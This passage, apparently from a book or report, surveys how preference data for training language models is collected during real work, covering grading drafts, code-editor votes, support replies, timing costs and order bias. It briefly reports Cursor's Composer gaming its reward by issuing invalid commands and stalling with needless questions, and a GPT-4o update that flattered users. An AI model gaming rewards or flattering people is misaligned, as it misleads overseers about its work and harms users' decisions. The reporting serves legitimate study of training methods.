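A controlled comparison gives better evidence that the model improved. Ten current or former members of the course staff judged comments on student answers that were not in the training data for either version of Llama. The answers came from three problems, on the Central Limit Theorem, bootstrapping (a way of estimating uncertainty by resampling data) and combinatorics.

Each evaluator saw 20 pairs of comments per problem, with the question, the student's answer and a sample solution. One comment in each pair came from GPT-4o, and the other from either the round 4 model or the original Llama model, which had only learned to imitate past comments. Evaluators didn't know which models were involved. They rated both comments from 1 to 5 for insight and for naturalness, then picked the one that better fitted their teaching, or marked both as inappropriate for students.

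They preferred the round 4 model 56.8% of the time and GPT-4o 40.2% of the time. If they had no preference, a gap that large would occur by chance about seven times in a thousand (p = 0.007). The round 4 model's lead is clear but modest, at about 0.35 points on the Bradley-Terry scale.

The insight ratings help explain the round 4 model's lead. It averaged 3.13, compared with 2.79 for GPT-4o and 2.82 for the imitation-only model. Since imitation alone only matched GPT-4o, the improvement seems to have come from the later rounds of training. Naturalness ratings did not differ significantly. Evaluators who preferred the round 4 model mentioned its specific, encouraging and practical comments, while those who preferred GPT-4o liked its brevity and found the round 4 model wordy or awkward.

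Evaluators rejected both comments in only 3.0% of cases. In round 5 of the real course, assistants wrote their own comment 58.7% of the time.

The two figures measure different things. Evaluators marked "neither" when both comments fell below the minimum standard for students, and they could not write their own. Graders could compare the drafts with the comment they had in mind, and could reject an acceptable draft in favor of their own. They also had to send the result to a student. The problems and people differed too, so the setting may not explain the whole gap. But a developer who saw only the 3% might expect staff to accept nearly every draft, and would badly overestimate how much writing the tool replaces.

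Woodrow and colleagues also had GPT-4o score comments against a rubric, and the results hint at what the assistants found missing. The trained model scored higher than the assistants for correctness (0.932 against 0.852) and overall (0.724 against 0.682). But for suggestions for improvement it scored 0.163, below GPT-4o's 0.229 and about half the assistants' 0.321. This is odd, because its training data mostly favoured the assistants' own writing. The scores are weak evidence, since an AI judge produced them using a rubric that its designers intended only for incorrect answers. Still, assistants who wanted to tell students what to do next would have had a reason to keep writing their own comments.

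The study leaves out several measurements that matter for judging the loop. Woodrow and colleagues did not time the assistants, so we can't convert the 41% acceptance rate into hours saved. They could not measure agreement between assistants, because no two commented on the same answer. No group of assistants graded without drafts, so we can't tell how much the drafts influenced the comments assistants wrote themselves. The researchers also did not examine whether students learned more.

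### Paired completions in a code editor

A grader has to submit a response for every answer, but a programmer can ignore a suggestion and keep typing, which greatly affects how much data a loop collects.

*Copilot Arena* describes a free Visual Studio Code extension released by researchers at Carnegie Mellon and UC Berkeley. When the programmer pauses for half a second, the extension requests completions from two of ten models. It waits until both are ready, then stacks them in random order. Pressing Tab accepts the top one and Shift-Tab the bottom one, and the extension then reveals which models wrote them. Users received free access to the models but no other payment.

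Over three months, 1,642 people used the extension. It served more than 4.5 million suggestions and collected 11,604 votes, or about one vote for every 388 suggestions. If the total counts the two completions in a pair separately, that is about one vote for every 194 pairs. The average user voted about seven times.

Users did not necessarily read every completion they were served, so 0.26% is not an acceptance rate in the usual sense. When both models wrote the same thing or one returned nothing, the extension showed a single completion, leaving users nothing to compare.

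De Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues (2026), in *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion*, give a rough idea of how many suggestions go unused in a commercial product. They work at JetBrains, whose code editors show one suggestion at a time. Of the completions that the company's cloud service starts generating, 31% reach the screen; the rest do not, often because the programmer has already typed something else. Users accept 31% of the completions they see, so they accept about 9.6% of all those the service starts.

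That is still roughly 20 to 40 times Copilot Arena's yield. The two systems count suggestions differently, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but the paired design probably explains part of the gap. Two completions take longer to read than one, and longer to arrive because the user has to wait for the slower model. Copilot Arena's users voted less often as the delay grew. The researchers responded by pairing fast models more often, which cut the median wait from 1.61 to 1.07 seconds.

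Users who voted took a median of 7 seconds after the completions appeared, which the researchers take as a sign that people considered both options. The delay suggests that most votes weren't reflexes. But users accepted the top completion 86% of the time, and 7 seconds is also long enough to read only that one and press Tab to accept it.

The researchers used the votes only to rank the ten models, not to train any. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each language model one score. The resulting ranking had almost no correlation with three standard coding tests (between −0.15 and 0.10, where 1 would mean identical order). Its correlation with the coding section of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots' answers, was 0.62. These correlations are imprecise because each comparison included at most ten models, but they fit the idea that choices made during real work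 contain information that coding tests miss. The relative strength of the models also changed considerably between website programming and algorithm problems.

Noisy votes harm a ranking less than they harm training. The extension randomized positions, so a habit of accepting the top completion helps each model about equally and largely averages out of the ranking. In a DPO dataset, the same habit would mislabel individual pairs. Converting the votes into training data would also require the code and both completions, which users' privacy settings could prevent the researchers from storing. Even if every vote had been usable, three months of collection would have produced less than a fifth as many comparisons as OpenAI's summarization project.

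### A customer support desk

Customer support is closer to grading, since every message needs a reply. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a paired loop at Airbnb that did train on the choices. Forty support staff saw two suggested replies in random order while handling customers' messages. They recorded which reply was better and by how much, whether they would use it, and why. They also judged the help documents the system had retrieved and pointed out missing information.

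This requires much more than a click. The channel allowed hours for a response, so staff had time to fill everything in. They labelled over 5,000 cases, with each person labelling about 11 a day. If all 40 took part every day, that is only 11 or 12 working days of data.

Zhao and colleagues trained the reply model with ORPO, a method related to DPO that uses no reference model. In paired comparisons, people preferred the new model's replies 60.12% of the time and the old model's 33.32%. The rate at which staff adopted suggestions rose by 4.5%. As in the grading course, a large lead in side-by-side comparisons came with a much smaller change in what people were willing to send. The old model was also trained on less data, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from collecting labels during live work.

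One experiment compared training on replies that staff preferred with training on replies they also used. Training on pairs with a clear preference raised an automated helpfulness score from 0.694 to 0.766, but the model got worse at citing the same help documents as human staff, with the citation score falling from 0.123 to 0.109. The researchers then kept only the pairs in which the staff member had also adopted the reply. Helpfulness fell to 0.718 and the citation score rose to 0.137, both above their starting values.

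Asking "would you send this?" provided information that asking "which is better?" had missed. The citation scores are all low and come from one dataset, but the result supports recording the two judgements separately.

A language model checked the staff's labeled examples before training and removed 34.5% of those intended for the reply model. The filter improved citations, but helpfulness was almost the same with it (0.703) as without it (0.696), so the removed labels apparently made no difference to helpfulness.

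Small models benefited most. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters went from 0.379 to 0.606 for helpfulness, while one with 70 billion went from 0.632 to 0.644. Part of this score comes from another model that Airbnb had trained on staff preferences, so some of the improvement could reflect Airbnb's preferred style. A team with a strong model would probably still gain less from such a loop than a team with a weak one.

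Zhao and colleagues also tested whether staff had to label while the customer was waiting. Preference labels made after the reply were about as consistent with what staff had sent as labels made before it, so the researchers recommend comparing outputs after the reply when customers expect quick answers. This may be sensible for data collection, but it gives up the loop's main attraction, because a choice made after the reply doesn't save staff from writing it.

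### Coding products that learn from acceptances

Companies that make commercial code editors collect far more acceptances than any of these projects, but they describe using this data for purposes other than training with DPO on people's choices.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give the clearest explanation of the alternative. Suppose Cursor wants its Tab model to show a suggestion only if the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

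$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. A model that maximizes this reward learns to make no suggestion when acceptance is unlikely. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and the possibility of jumping elsewhere in the code.

The method needs feedback on the current version of the model, so Cursor releases new versions throughout the day. Releasing one and gathering data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Assuming that programmers gave the model as many opportunities as before, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$), so the gain was mainly fewer interruptions. The model would not have learned to hold back suggestions from preference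 pairs, because both options in each pair are suggestions.

JetBrains found a similar trade-off with a simpler approach. De Moor and colleagues used acceptances to train small classifiers, one to decide whether to request a completion from the language model and another to decide whether to show it. They treated every suggestion that the programmer rejected or ignored as a negative example. In live tests, the second classifier raised the acceptance rate by 33% to 48%, depending on the programming language, but the share of code that programmers produced through completions fell by 10% to 14%. Those falls were not statistically significant, with about 60 to 150 people in each group.

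JetBrains uses DPO for its language model, but the preference pairs come from an AI judge rather than from users' clicks. *Mellum* (2025), an account of that model, describes sampling several completions for the same piece of code and having the judge score them as good or bad. The company also had a large record of completions that users had accepted, and privacy may be part of the reason it didn't use them for DPO. De Moor and colleagues had logs of typing speed and similar details from thousands of users, but they collected the surrounding code only from internal users, and DPO can't use a click without the text.

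GitHub is less restrictive. In March 2026 it announced that from 24 April it would train on data from individual users of its Copilot assistant unless they opted out. The data include suggestions that users accept or modify, the code around the cursor, and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. GitHub had already trained on data from Microsoft employees and reported higher acceptance rates in several programming languages, but it gave no figures and didn't explain the training method. Business accounts are exempt (GitHub, *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service*, 2026), so the people whose choices shape the model are not a representative sample of its users.

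GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that an earlier custom model had a 12% higher acceptance rate and 20% more "accepted and retained characters". Measuring retention as well as acceptance is useful because programmers sometimes accept a suggestion just to look at it properly and then delete it.

Cursor took this further with Composer, a model for longer coding tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe turning users' responses into rewards and releasing a new version as often as every five hours. In a live test, the share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

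The model also learned to exploit the records. The training program originally discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so Composer began issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a penalty. Later, it began asking unnecessary questions to put off risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor fixed the first problem by counting invalid commands as failures and the second by changing the reward.

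Offline DPO on a fixed batch of pairs doesn't give a model the same immediate opportunity, but the first case still shows loop designers that discarding an inconvenient kind of record is safe only if the model can't learn to produce more of that kind.

### Paired responses in chat products

Some chat products ask ordinary users to choose between two full responses. Google's AI Studio, a website for trying out its models, occasionally shows users a side-by-side comparison called Inline Preference Voting. According to Google's *Feedback* policy, the company records the conversation, both responses, the user's choice and which model generated the response, which is everything needed to build a preference pair. The policy allows Google to use the feedback to develop its machine learning technology, but does not specify whether it trains on the votes or only uses them to compare models.

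ChatGPT users see similar comparisons, and some resent them. In *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, one user objects to testing the product for free and deletes the chat whenever asked to choose. In another post, *Stupid Feature*, a user complains of having to choose between two wrong answers and, once, between two identical ones. Two complaints aren't enough to tell how common these reactions are, but if some users leave when asked to choose, those who answer are a self-selected group.

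OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists side-by-side preferences among the measures the company checks when it tests a new model on a small group of users, along with thumbs-up ratings and usage patterns. For an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after its release.

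The company believes that several changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping this behaviour in check, and that user ratings probably made the behaviour worse because they can favour agreeable answers. It can't say how much the ratings contributed. The testing failure is clearer. OpenAI trusted the small group of users, who seemed to like the new model, over some of its expert testers, who felt that something was slightly off. Collecting more ratings from the same users would hardly have helped, because they were accurately reporting what they liked.

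Meta ran into a milder version of the problem when it trained on a single kind of click. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart emoji that people can attach to a message from the company's chatbot. Only about one message in 1,000 gets one. The researchers trained a reward model to predict which responses would get a heart, using a million examples in which hearts were over-represented at 10%. The model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate of hearts across ten versions of the chatbot, so even very sparse clicks can predict future clicks well.

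They then trained the chatbot partly on the predicted hearts, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, a small weight on hearts increased them by 9.7%, and a weight three times as large increased them by 28%. The larger weight also caused a greater drop in the helpfulness score. The chatbot's tone became bubblier, and heavy training on hearts could make it end conversations with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

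The reward model also sometimes scored correct refusals too low, because people rarely send a heart to a chatbot after it refuses a request. Han and colleagues tried filtering such cases out of the data, but this barely helped, so they relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the bias.

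## How much human time does the loop save?

Woodrow and colleagues did not time their graders, so any figure for the hours their loop saved is an estimate. A simple formula shows what the savings depend on.

Suppose that reading one candidate takes $r$ seconds, deciding takes $d$ seconds, and writing a comment from scratch takes $w$ seconds. The grader accepts a candidate on a share $a$ of the answers and writes a comment for the rest. The average time per answer is

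$$T = 2r + d + (1-a)w$$

Without the loop, it is just $w$. (The grader has to read the student's work either way, so that time drops out.) The loop therefore saves time only if

$$a > \frac{2r + d}{w}$$

If $r = 20$ seconds (enough to read about 80 words at an ordinary speed), $d = 5$ seconds and $w = 120$ seconds, the threshold is 45/120, or 37.5%. The table applies these three assumed times to the acceptance rates from the probability course.

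| Round | Acceptance rate | Time per comment | Compared with writing every comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.8% | 130 s | 10 s slower |
| 2 | 50.8% | 104 s | 16 s faster |
| 3 | 31.1% | 128 s | 8 s slower |
| 5 | 41.3% | 115 s | 5 s faster |

The average saving across the four rounds is 0.6 seconds per comment, which is negligible. Even round 5, with 289 students and perhaps three problems, would have saved only a little over an hour of staff time.

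The answer depends heavily on how long a comment is assumed to take to write, so an acceptance rate alone can't show whether a loop is saving work. If a comment takes four minutes, the threshold drops to about 19% and every round saves time, but if it takes one minute, the threshold is 75% and every round loses time.

Showing a second draft adds 20 seconds of reading to every answer, so it saves time overall only if it raises the acceptance rate by more than 20/120, or about 17 percentage points. In round 5, graders sent GPT-4o's draft for 13.8% of answers. Removing it would have added at most 17 seconds of writing per answer and saved 20 seconds of reading. The less popular draft also took more time than it saved in rounds 1 and 3. On these assumptions, a product meant only to save time would usually show one draft, and graders spend the extra time on the second to produce training data.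 A grader can avoid the extra reading by sending the first draft that looks good enough, but the click is then recorded as a comparison the grader didn't make.

### Edits and mistakes

Graders can also edit a draft, and somebody may have to correct a bad one after it goes out. Let $e$ be the share of answers where the grader edits a draft, which takes $m$ seconds, and let $a$ now cover only drafts sent unchanged. Let $q$ be the share of those drafts that need correcting later, at $c$ seconds each. Then

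$$T = 2r + d + em + (1-a-e)w + aqc$$

An edit that takes 60 seconds saves half as much writing time as an acceptance does. The table's figures therefore depend on how Woodrow and colleagues counted edited drafts, which they don't specify. If half of the "own" comments in round 3 were 60-second edits, that round would save 13 seconds per answer instead of losing 8.

Corrections, by contrast, reduce the time saved. If 5% of accepted drafts contain a mistake that a student later queries, and each query takes ten minutes to resolve, corrections add an average of 30 seconds to every acceptance. With no edits, the threshold rises from 37.5% to 50%, and only round 2 still breaks even. If that share rose above 12.5%, the loop would lose time even if graders accepted every draft. Handwritten comments contain mistakes too, so $q$ should count only the extra ones. Mistakes that nobody notices take up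 no staff time, though they may do the student considerable harm.

### Timed experiments

*AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* reports timings from a randomized experiment. Eleven teaching assistants on a machine learning course handled about 2,800 answers over a semester. They saw one AI draft for a random half of the answers, after they had finished grading. Comments were optional in both halves.

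The drafts raised the share of answers that assistants commented on by 10.8 percentage points and the average length of feedback by 40 characters. When assistants did comment, having a draft made no significant difference to the time they took, either per comment or per character. Overall, they spent 10.55 seconds longer per answer when they saw a draft.

The formula helps explain this. Only 22% of the timed answers without drafts received a comment, so most answers had no writing time to save. At two minutes per comment, writing averages 27 seconds per answer, while reading and judging one draft on every answer takes 25 seconds per answer, so almost no acceptance rate could have produced a worthwhile saving.

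Dividing the extra time by the extra comments gives about 98 seconds for each additional comment, which may still be a good use of an assistant's time, though it doesn't lighten the workload. Assistants described the drafts as starting points that they had to check and edit, and they used the drafts less as the semester went on.

People can like drafts that don't save them time. Before the experiment, five former assistants ranked drafts from four models alongside the option of writing from scratch, and writing from scratch came last. Their rankings imply that they would choose the best model's draft over writing their own about 82% of the time, although an estimate from five people is very imprecise. Participants in the FeedbackWriter trial also found suggestions convenient and easy to modify. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* reports that when the AI's assessment of a student's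 work differed from theirs, they rechecked their own. This caught mistakes they had overlooked, but rechecking takes time. Schroeder and colleagues likewise found that AI suggestions did not speed up annotators in a text-labelling task.

Drafts are least useful when the work needs little feedback. In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), participants ranked AI feedback on student proofs against feedback from human graders and against writing their own. Where no human grader had left a comment, they slightly preferred writing their own to using the AI's, in 60 of 112 rankings. The paper's explanation is that the AI wrote at length when the work needed little or no feedback. By the formula, if "Nice use of independence" takes 15 seconds to type, a draft that takes 45 seconds to read and decide on can't save time at any acceptance rate. A grading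 tool could probably save more time by hiding its drafts on correct answers than by improving them.

### The cost of a click, a pair and a comment

People making claims about efficiency often mix up the time per click, the time per useful training pair, and the time per finished piece of work.

In the worked example, a click takes 45 seconds, including reading and deciding. A finished comment in round 1 takes 130 seconds, because graders usually had to write one after reading both drafts. Since graders had to comment anyway, it is fair to count only the extra 10 seconds per answer as data collection. Over 1,000 answers, that comes to 2.9 hours and yields 288 choices between two drafts, at 36 seconds each. Having someone compare the same drafts as a separate task would take 45 seconds each.

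So a loop can take more of its users' time than it saves and still be an efficient way to collect data. Round 1 added nearly three hours to the graders' work, which a developer could consider little time for the comparisons it produced. Rounds 2 and 5 saved time overall, so their comparisons took no extra time.

A useful pair must also be labelled correctly. If a fifth of the clicks in round 1 were mistaken, the human time per correctly labelled choice would rise from 36 to 45 seconds, and the developer would still train on the mistakes. There are more pairs with a handwritten comment on the winning side, but the graders would have written many of those comments without the loop.

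### Rating, comparing and ranking

The design of the interface affects all three demands on the person judging. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of asking for a judgement. The paper was written in 2022 and used a summarizer that is now old, but the timings are of people, so they probably still apply.

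The 360 participants adjusted either news summaries or the colours of a photograph. In each round, the system showed one or more versions, the participant judged them, and an optimizer chose new settings, such as the length of the summary. Participants completed at least four rounds, then could stop whenever they were satisfied, up to a maximum of 20. Each person used one of six interfaces. One was pointwise (rate one version on a slider), one was pairwise (pick the better of two, with ties allowed), and four were listwise (rate or rank several versions together).

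Rating a single summary took about as long as comparing two, so the time per summary was significantly lower with pairs. People who rated one summary at a time also needed more rounds. Lists took longer than pairs in each round, but neither the time per summary nor the number of rounds differed significantly. Ou and colleagues recommend pairs when speed matters most, and a list that lets people show how much they prefer one summary to another when the number of rounds is limited. Among other checks, they excluded anyone who spent less than three seconds per round on the text, so the timings come from fairly attentive people.

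Ranking several responses at once can produce more pairs in the same time than comparing two at a time. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026) describes how annotators for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that led to ChatGPT, ranked between four and nine responses at once. Ranking four gives six pairs, and ranking nine gives 36. If the time per response stays constant, ranking four takes twice as long as comparing two and yields six times as many pairs.

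The gain is smaller than it looks, because some pairs follow from others. Once an annotator has ranked A above B and B above C, the pair A over C adds no information. OpenAI put all the pairs from one prompt in a single training step to reduce overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of its examples too closely.

Lists also suit paid labelling much better than daily work, because they make pairs cheaper for the developer but slow the grader down. A grader who has to read four drafts to send one comment spends 85 seconds before writing anything, so the break-even acceptance rate is 71%.

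### Comparing groups

In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried to get more information from each click by letting people compare groups of videos of simulated robots. Their interface, IGC, groups the clips by similarity in a circular chart, where clicking on an outer segment selects a cluster. The person picks two clusters, removes any clips that don't belong, and marks one cluster as better.

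One such choice produces many pairs. With $m$ clips in one group and $n$ in the other, the program could form $mn$ pairs, but when the researchers tried this, the robots often got stuck in mediocre behaviour. The researchers instead used the larger of $m$ and $n$, the fewest pairs that include every clip at least once. Two groups of eight give eight pairs instead of 64.

Ten people with at least a year's experience in reinforcement learning taught a one-legged robot to move to the right, giving feedback for 21 minutes with IGC and 21 minutes with an ordinary pairwise interface. IGC produced 86.7% more pairs, and 10.8% of its pairs were wrong, compared with 12.8% for the pairwise interface. These averages imply about 91% more correct pairs. The robots trained with IGC also scored higher on average, but with ten people the difference was not statistically significant.

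Participants found IGC harder to learn and more mentally demanding, so they saved some of that time by working harder. Its pairs may also be less useful for training. In a simulation with equal numbers of pairs, robots trained on groups chosen by an algorithm performed worse than robots trained on ordinary pairs. Groups chosen by a simulated person who looked for varied comparisons gave much better results than the algorithm's groups, and slightly but not significantly better results than ordinary pairs. The person's freedom to explore seems to matter at least as much as the grouping.

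IGC seems unlikely to work for written feedback. People can take in several short clips at a glance, but they have to read paragraphs one by one. DPO also needs both responses in a pair to answer the same prompt, so comments on different students' work could not be paired. Kompatscher and colleagues recommend fewer than 200 clips per round and doubt that their design would scale to language models.

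### Splitting text into claims

*DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes an interface meant to make text responses easier to read. It uses GPT-4 to split two long responses into short claims, each with one piece of information. It prints less relevant claims in paler grey and draws links between similar claims in the two responses, so people can skim the minor points and see where the responses differ. The full text stays available.

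The researchers recruited 160 native English speakers online. Each person made five comparisons with DxHF and five with a plain side-by-side view. A choice counted as correct if it matched the preference recorded in a public dataset from Anthropic. Accuracy was 66.3% with DxHF and 61.6% without it, and the gain was larger (6.4 points) among people who were not fully certain of their choices.

DxHF was also slower, by an average of 18 seconds per comparison. Some participants nevertheless said it made comparing faster, which is a good reason to measure time directly instead of relying on self-reports. The researchers suggest that people needed time to learn the tool and explore its features, and a session of five comparisons gives them little time to get faster.

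Even so, the slower DxHF comparisons may save a labelling project time overall. Guessing would be right half the time, so a vote's usefulness depends on how far accuracy exceeds 50%. The plain view exceeds it by 11.6 points and DxHF by 16.3. If errors are independent, the number of votes needed to reach a given level of confidence falls with roughly the square of that margin, so one DxHF vote provides about as much information as two ordinary ones. Since a DxHF comparison takes 18 seconds longer, it would save time whenever an ordinary one takes more than 18 seconds, as it probably does for two passages of at least five sentences each. But the accuracy gain is uncertain (p = 0.03), and extra votes can't remove errors that all labellers share.

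For a grader, adding 18 seconds to every answer would raise the break-even acceptance rate from 37.5% to 52.5%, which is higher than any acceptance rate in the course. Shi and colleagues also warn that DxHF is poorly suited to judging tone, style or coherence, which matter a lot in comments to students.

A follow-up study with 36 people tested which features helped. Accuracy was 66.7% with the full interface, 65.7% without the links and about 63% without the shading. Each figure comes from only 108 comparisons, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

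### Asking about fewer pairs

Active selection, which means asking people only about the pairs the model would learn most from, can also save time. Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025) designed a version for DPO in *ACTIVEDPO*.

In each round of the experiments, the current model wrote three responses to each of 1,000 prompts. That gave three possible pairs per prompt, or 3,000 in total, and the method picked 50 of them for labelling. The program then trained the model on those 50 with DPO and started again with new responses.

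To choose a pair, the method uses the reward that DPO implicitly assigns to a response, which is $\beta$ times the log-ratio plus a term that cancels within a pair. It calculates the gradient of this reward for both responses and takes the difference, $g$. This is the direction in which a label on that pair would push the model. The pair's score is

$$\sqrt{g^\top V^{-1} g}$$

where $V$ is a matrix built up from the gradients of pairs already selected. If earlier labels have already pushed the model in similar directions, $V$ is large in those directions and the score is low. A high score means that the pair would teach something that the previous labels haven't covered. The program updates $V$ after every selection, so it also avoids choosing 50 near-copies in one batch.

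Longer responses tend to have smaller gradients, which would bias the method towards short text, so Lin and colleagues rescale every gradient to the same magnitude. They also compress each gradient to 8,192 numbers to make the calculation practical.

The experiments covered Reddit summaries and long answers to questions, using several small language models. For the same number of labels, the method generally produced responses with higher average rewards than random selection or two earlier selection methods. One of the earlier methods did worse than random selection on Llama-2, so a plausible rule for choosing pairs can make results worse.

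A reward model trained on older human preferences, rather than a person, chose the winner of each pair, and a reward model also scored the final responses. The experiments show that selecting pairs can reduce the number of labels needed from a judge that doesn't tire and takes the same time over every pair, but they didn't measure how much human time this saves. At 45 seconds per pair, a person would take 37.5 minutes to label 50 pairs, but unfamiliar pairs might take longer to judge and lead to more mistakes. If the selected pairs took twice as long as random ones, the method would have to halve the number of labels to break even.

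The labels may also be less reusable than labels from a random sample. Lin and colleagues gave two copies of one model different initial training, then trained both on the same three preference datasets. Of the three, the same dataset produced the highest win rate for one copy and the lowest for the other.

A grading loop can't skip the uninformative answers, because every student is waiting for a comment. It could still use active selection to decide when to show a second draft. If graders saw a second draft on only the most informative tenth of answers, the average time spent reading second drafts would fall from 20 seconds per answer to two.

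## Do people judge the two candidates or follow what they are shown?

The time estimates so far assume that graders read both drafts and click the better one. But a grader may click whichever draft comes first, which is order bias. Anchoring is less obvious. If both drafts praise a student's proof, the grader may miss a mistake that they would have caught without the drafts. A grader who avoids both problems can still choose correctly between two mediocre drafts and never think of the comment that would have helped the student most. We can call this confinement, because the grader considers only the drafts on the screen.

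The three effects damage a set of preference pairs differently. Order bias leads people to mark the wrong response as chosen. Anchoring moves a person's standard towards the model's outputs, so the labels can be consistent but wrong. Confinement leaves the best response out of the data, though every label may be right.

### The advantage of coming first

In *Copilot Arena*, a code editor extension, 86% of votes went to the top completion. The median time to vote was 6 seconds for the top completion and 9 seconds for the bottom one.

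The researchers also found that votes for the bottom completion took longer when the two completions were more alike, while votes for the top one did not. Comparing two nearly identical pieces of code should take extra time whichever one a person chooses. The most likely explanation is that many top votes came from people who read the top completion, found it usable and accepted it. That is a sensible way to write code, but their votes then give very little information about the bottom completion.

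If the better completion was on top in half of the pairs that people voted on, at most 64 of every 100 of these votes picked it, compared with about 50 from guessing. Of every 100 votes, 86 went to the top completion, but it was better in only 50 pairs, so at most 50 of those 86 votes were right. The total reaches 64 only if all 14 votes for the bottom completion were also right.

One way to get exactly 64% of votes right is to compare the completions properly on 28 votes out of 100 and pick the top one on the other 72. The 28 careful votes are all correct and split evenly between top and bottom, and half of the other 72 are correct by chance.

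The weak point of this argument is the assumption about which pairs people voted on. Random order guarantees an even split among the pairs the extension served, but users ignored nearly all of those. Suppose users read only the top completion, accept it if it's good and otherwise keep typing. Votes then pile up on pairs where the top completion happened to be good. If the better completion was on top in a share $s$ of the voted pairs, the largest possible share of correct votes is

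$$1 - |0.86 - s|$$

| Voted pairs with the better completion on top | Most votes that can be right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 64% |
| 60% | 74% |
| 70% | 84% |
| 86% | 100% |

In the extreme case, users see 1,000 pairs, 500 with the better completion on top and 500 with it below. They vote on 86 pairs from the first group and 14 from the second. The top completion gets 86% of the votes, even though every vote is for the better completion.

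Perfect accuracy is hard to believe, though, because a good top completion isn't necessarily better than the one below it. When both are usable, a person who stops at the first one picks the better of the two only half the time. The true figure could easily be above 64%, but we can't tell from the votes alone. A developer could estimate $s$ and the accuracy directly by asking other programmers to judge a sample of the voted pairs without seeing the votes.

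### Random order protects a ranking better than it protects a pair

Random order protected *Copilot Arena*'s ranking of models from this habit, but at a price in votes. Suppose model A writes a better completion than model B 70% of the time. If people compared properly on every vote, A would win 70% of them. If they compare on 28% of votes and take the top completion on the rest, A wins

$$0.28 \times 0.70 + 0.72 \times 0.50 = 0.556$$

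or 55.6%, since A is on top in half of the careless votes. The habit pulls every other match between two models towards 50% by the same factor, so the models stay in the same order. But A's lead over an even split falls from 20 points to 5.6, and it takes about 13 times as many votes to establish that lead with the same confidence.

If 64% of votes are right, 360 of every 1,000 pairs used in DPO train the model to prefer the worse response. Showing the responses in random order stops these mistakes from favouring one model's style, although it doesn't reveal which pairs are wrong. If a grading tool always put GPT-4o's draft first, people who habitually click the first draft would appear to prefer GPT-4o, and the trained model would learn to write like it.

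The winner's position may indicate how reliable a vote is. Under the pattern that reaches 64%, every vote for the bottom completion is right, but only 50 of the 86 votes for the top one are (58%). A developer could give bottom votes more weight in training or use only those votes, which would leave about 1,600 in *Copilot Arena*. But if selective voting explains the 86%, this would discard good data, so it makes sense to check a sample first.

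### Showing the same pair twice

Order bias is much smaller among people whose job is to compare responses. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which describes a dataset of paid annotators' preferences, reports a difference of only 5.1% between the two positions, in favour of the second response. It suggests that the response people read last may leave a stronger impression, or that stronger models may have written more of the second responses. Even if order bias explains the whole difference, it would limit accuracy to about 97% by the same arithmetic.

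The standard test for order bias is to show a pair again with the positions swapped. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) describes giving people 15 pairs of model outputs and the same 15 in reverse order, then counting how often their choices followed the position. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a large comparison of model outputs in several languages, the researchers repeated a random 10% of pairs with the positions swapped, and people gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time on average. Someone who picked the top output without comparing on 72% of votes, and compared properly on the rest, would pick the same output both times in only 28% of pairs.

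Paid annotators give much cleaner labels, perhaps because they have no faster key for the first option and no half-written line of code to finish. We can't assume that labels from a grading tool or code editor are as clean.

People also change their minds when what they are shown stays the same. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged identical pairs again three days later, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same response 73.9% of the time when they had first called it much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better. For this reason, the researchers tested their models only on the stronger preferences.

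Swapped repeats therefore need to be compared with repeats in the original order. If graders stick with their choice on 75% of unswapped repeats and 55% of swapped ones, they change it on 45% of swapped repeats, with order accounting for 20 of those points and ordinary inconsistency for the other 25. At the 45 seconds per comparison assumed earlier, 100 repeats, half of them swapped, would take 75 minutes and could barely detect a gap of that size. Graders would have to do the repeats as a separate task, since the students already have their comments. A code editor can't collect them during normal work, because the programmer has moved on.

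Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often form a preference on the spot from whatever seems relevant, so someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference that is defensible to train on. But the model shouldn't learn variation that depends on the order in which the candidates are shown, and a single click can't distinguish this variation from a weak preference.

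Asking people whether the order of the candidates influenced them probably won't help. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, and nobody mentioned position as a reason.

### What a suggested answer does to a judgement

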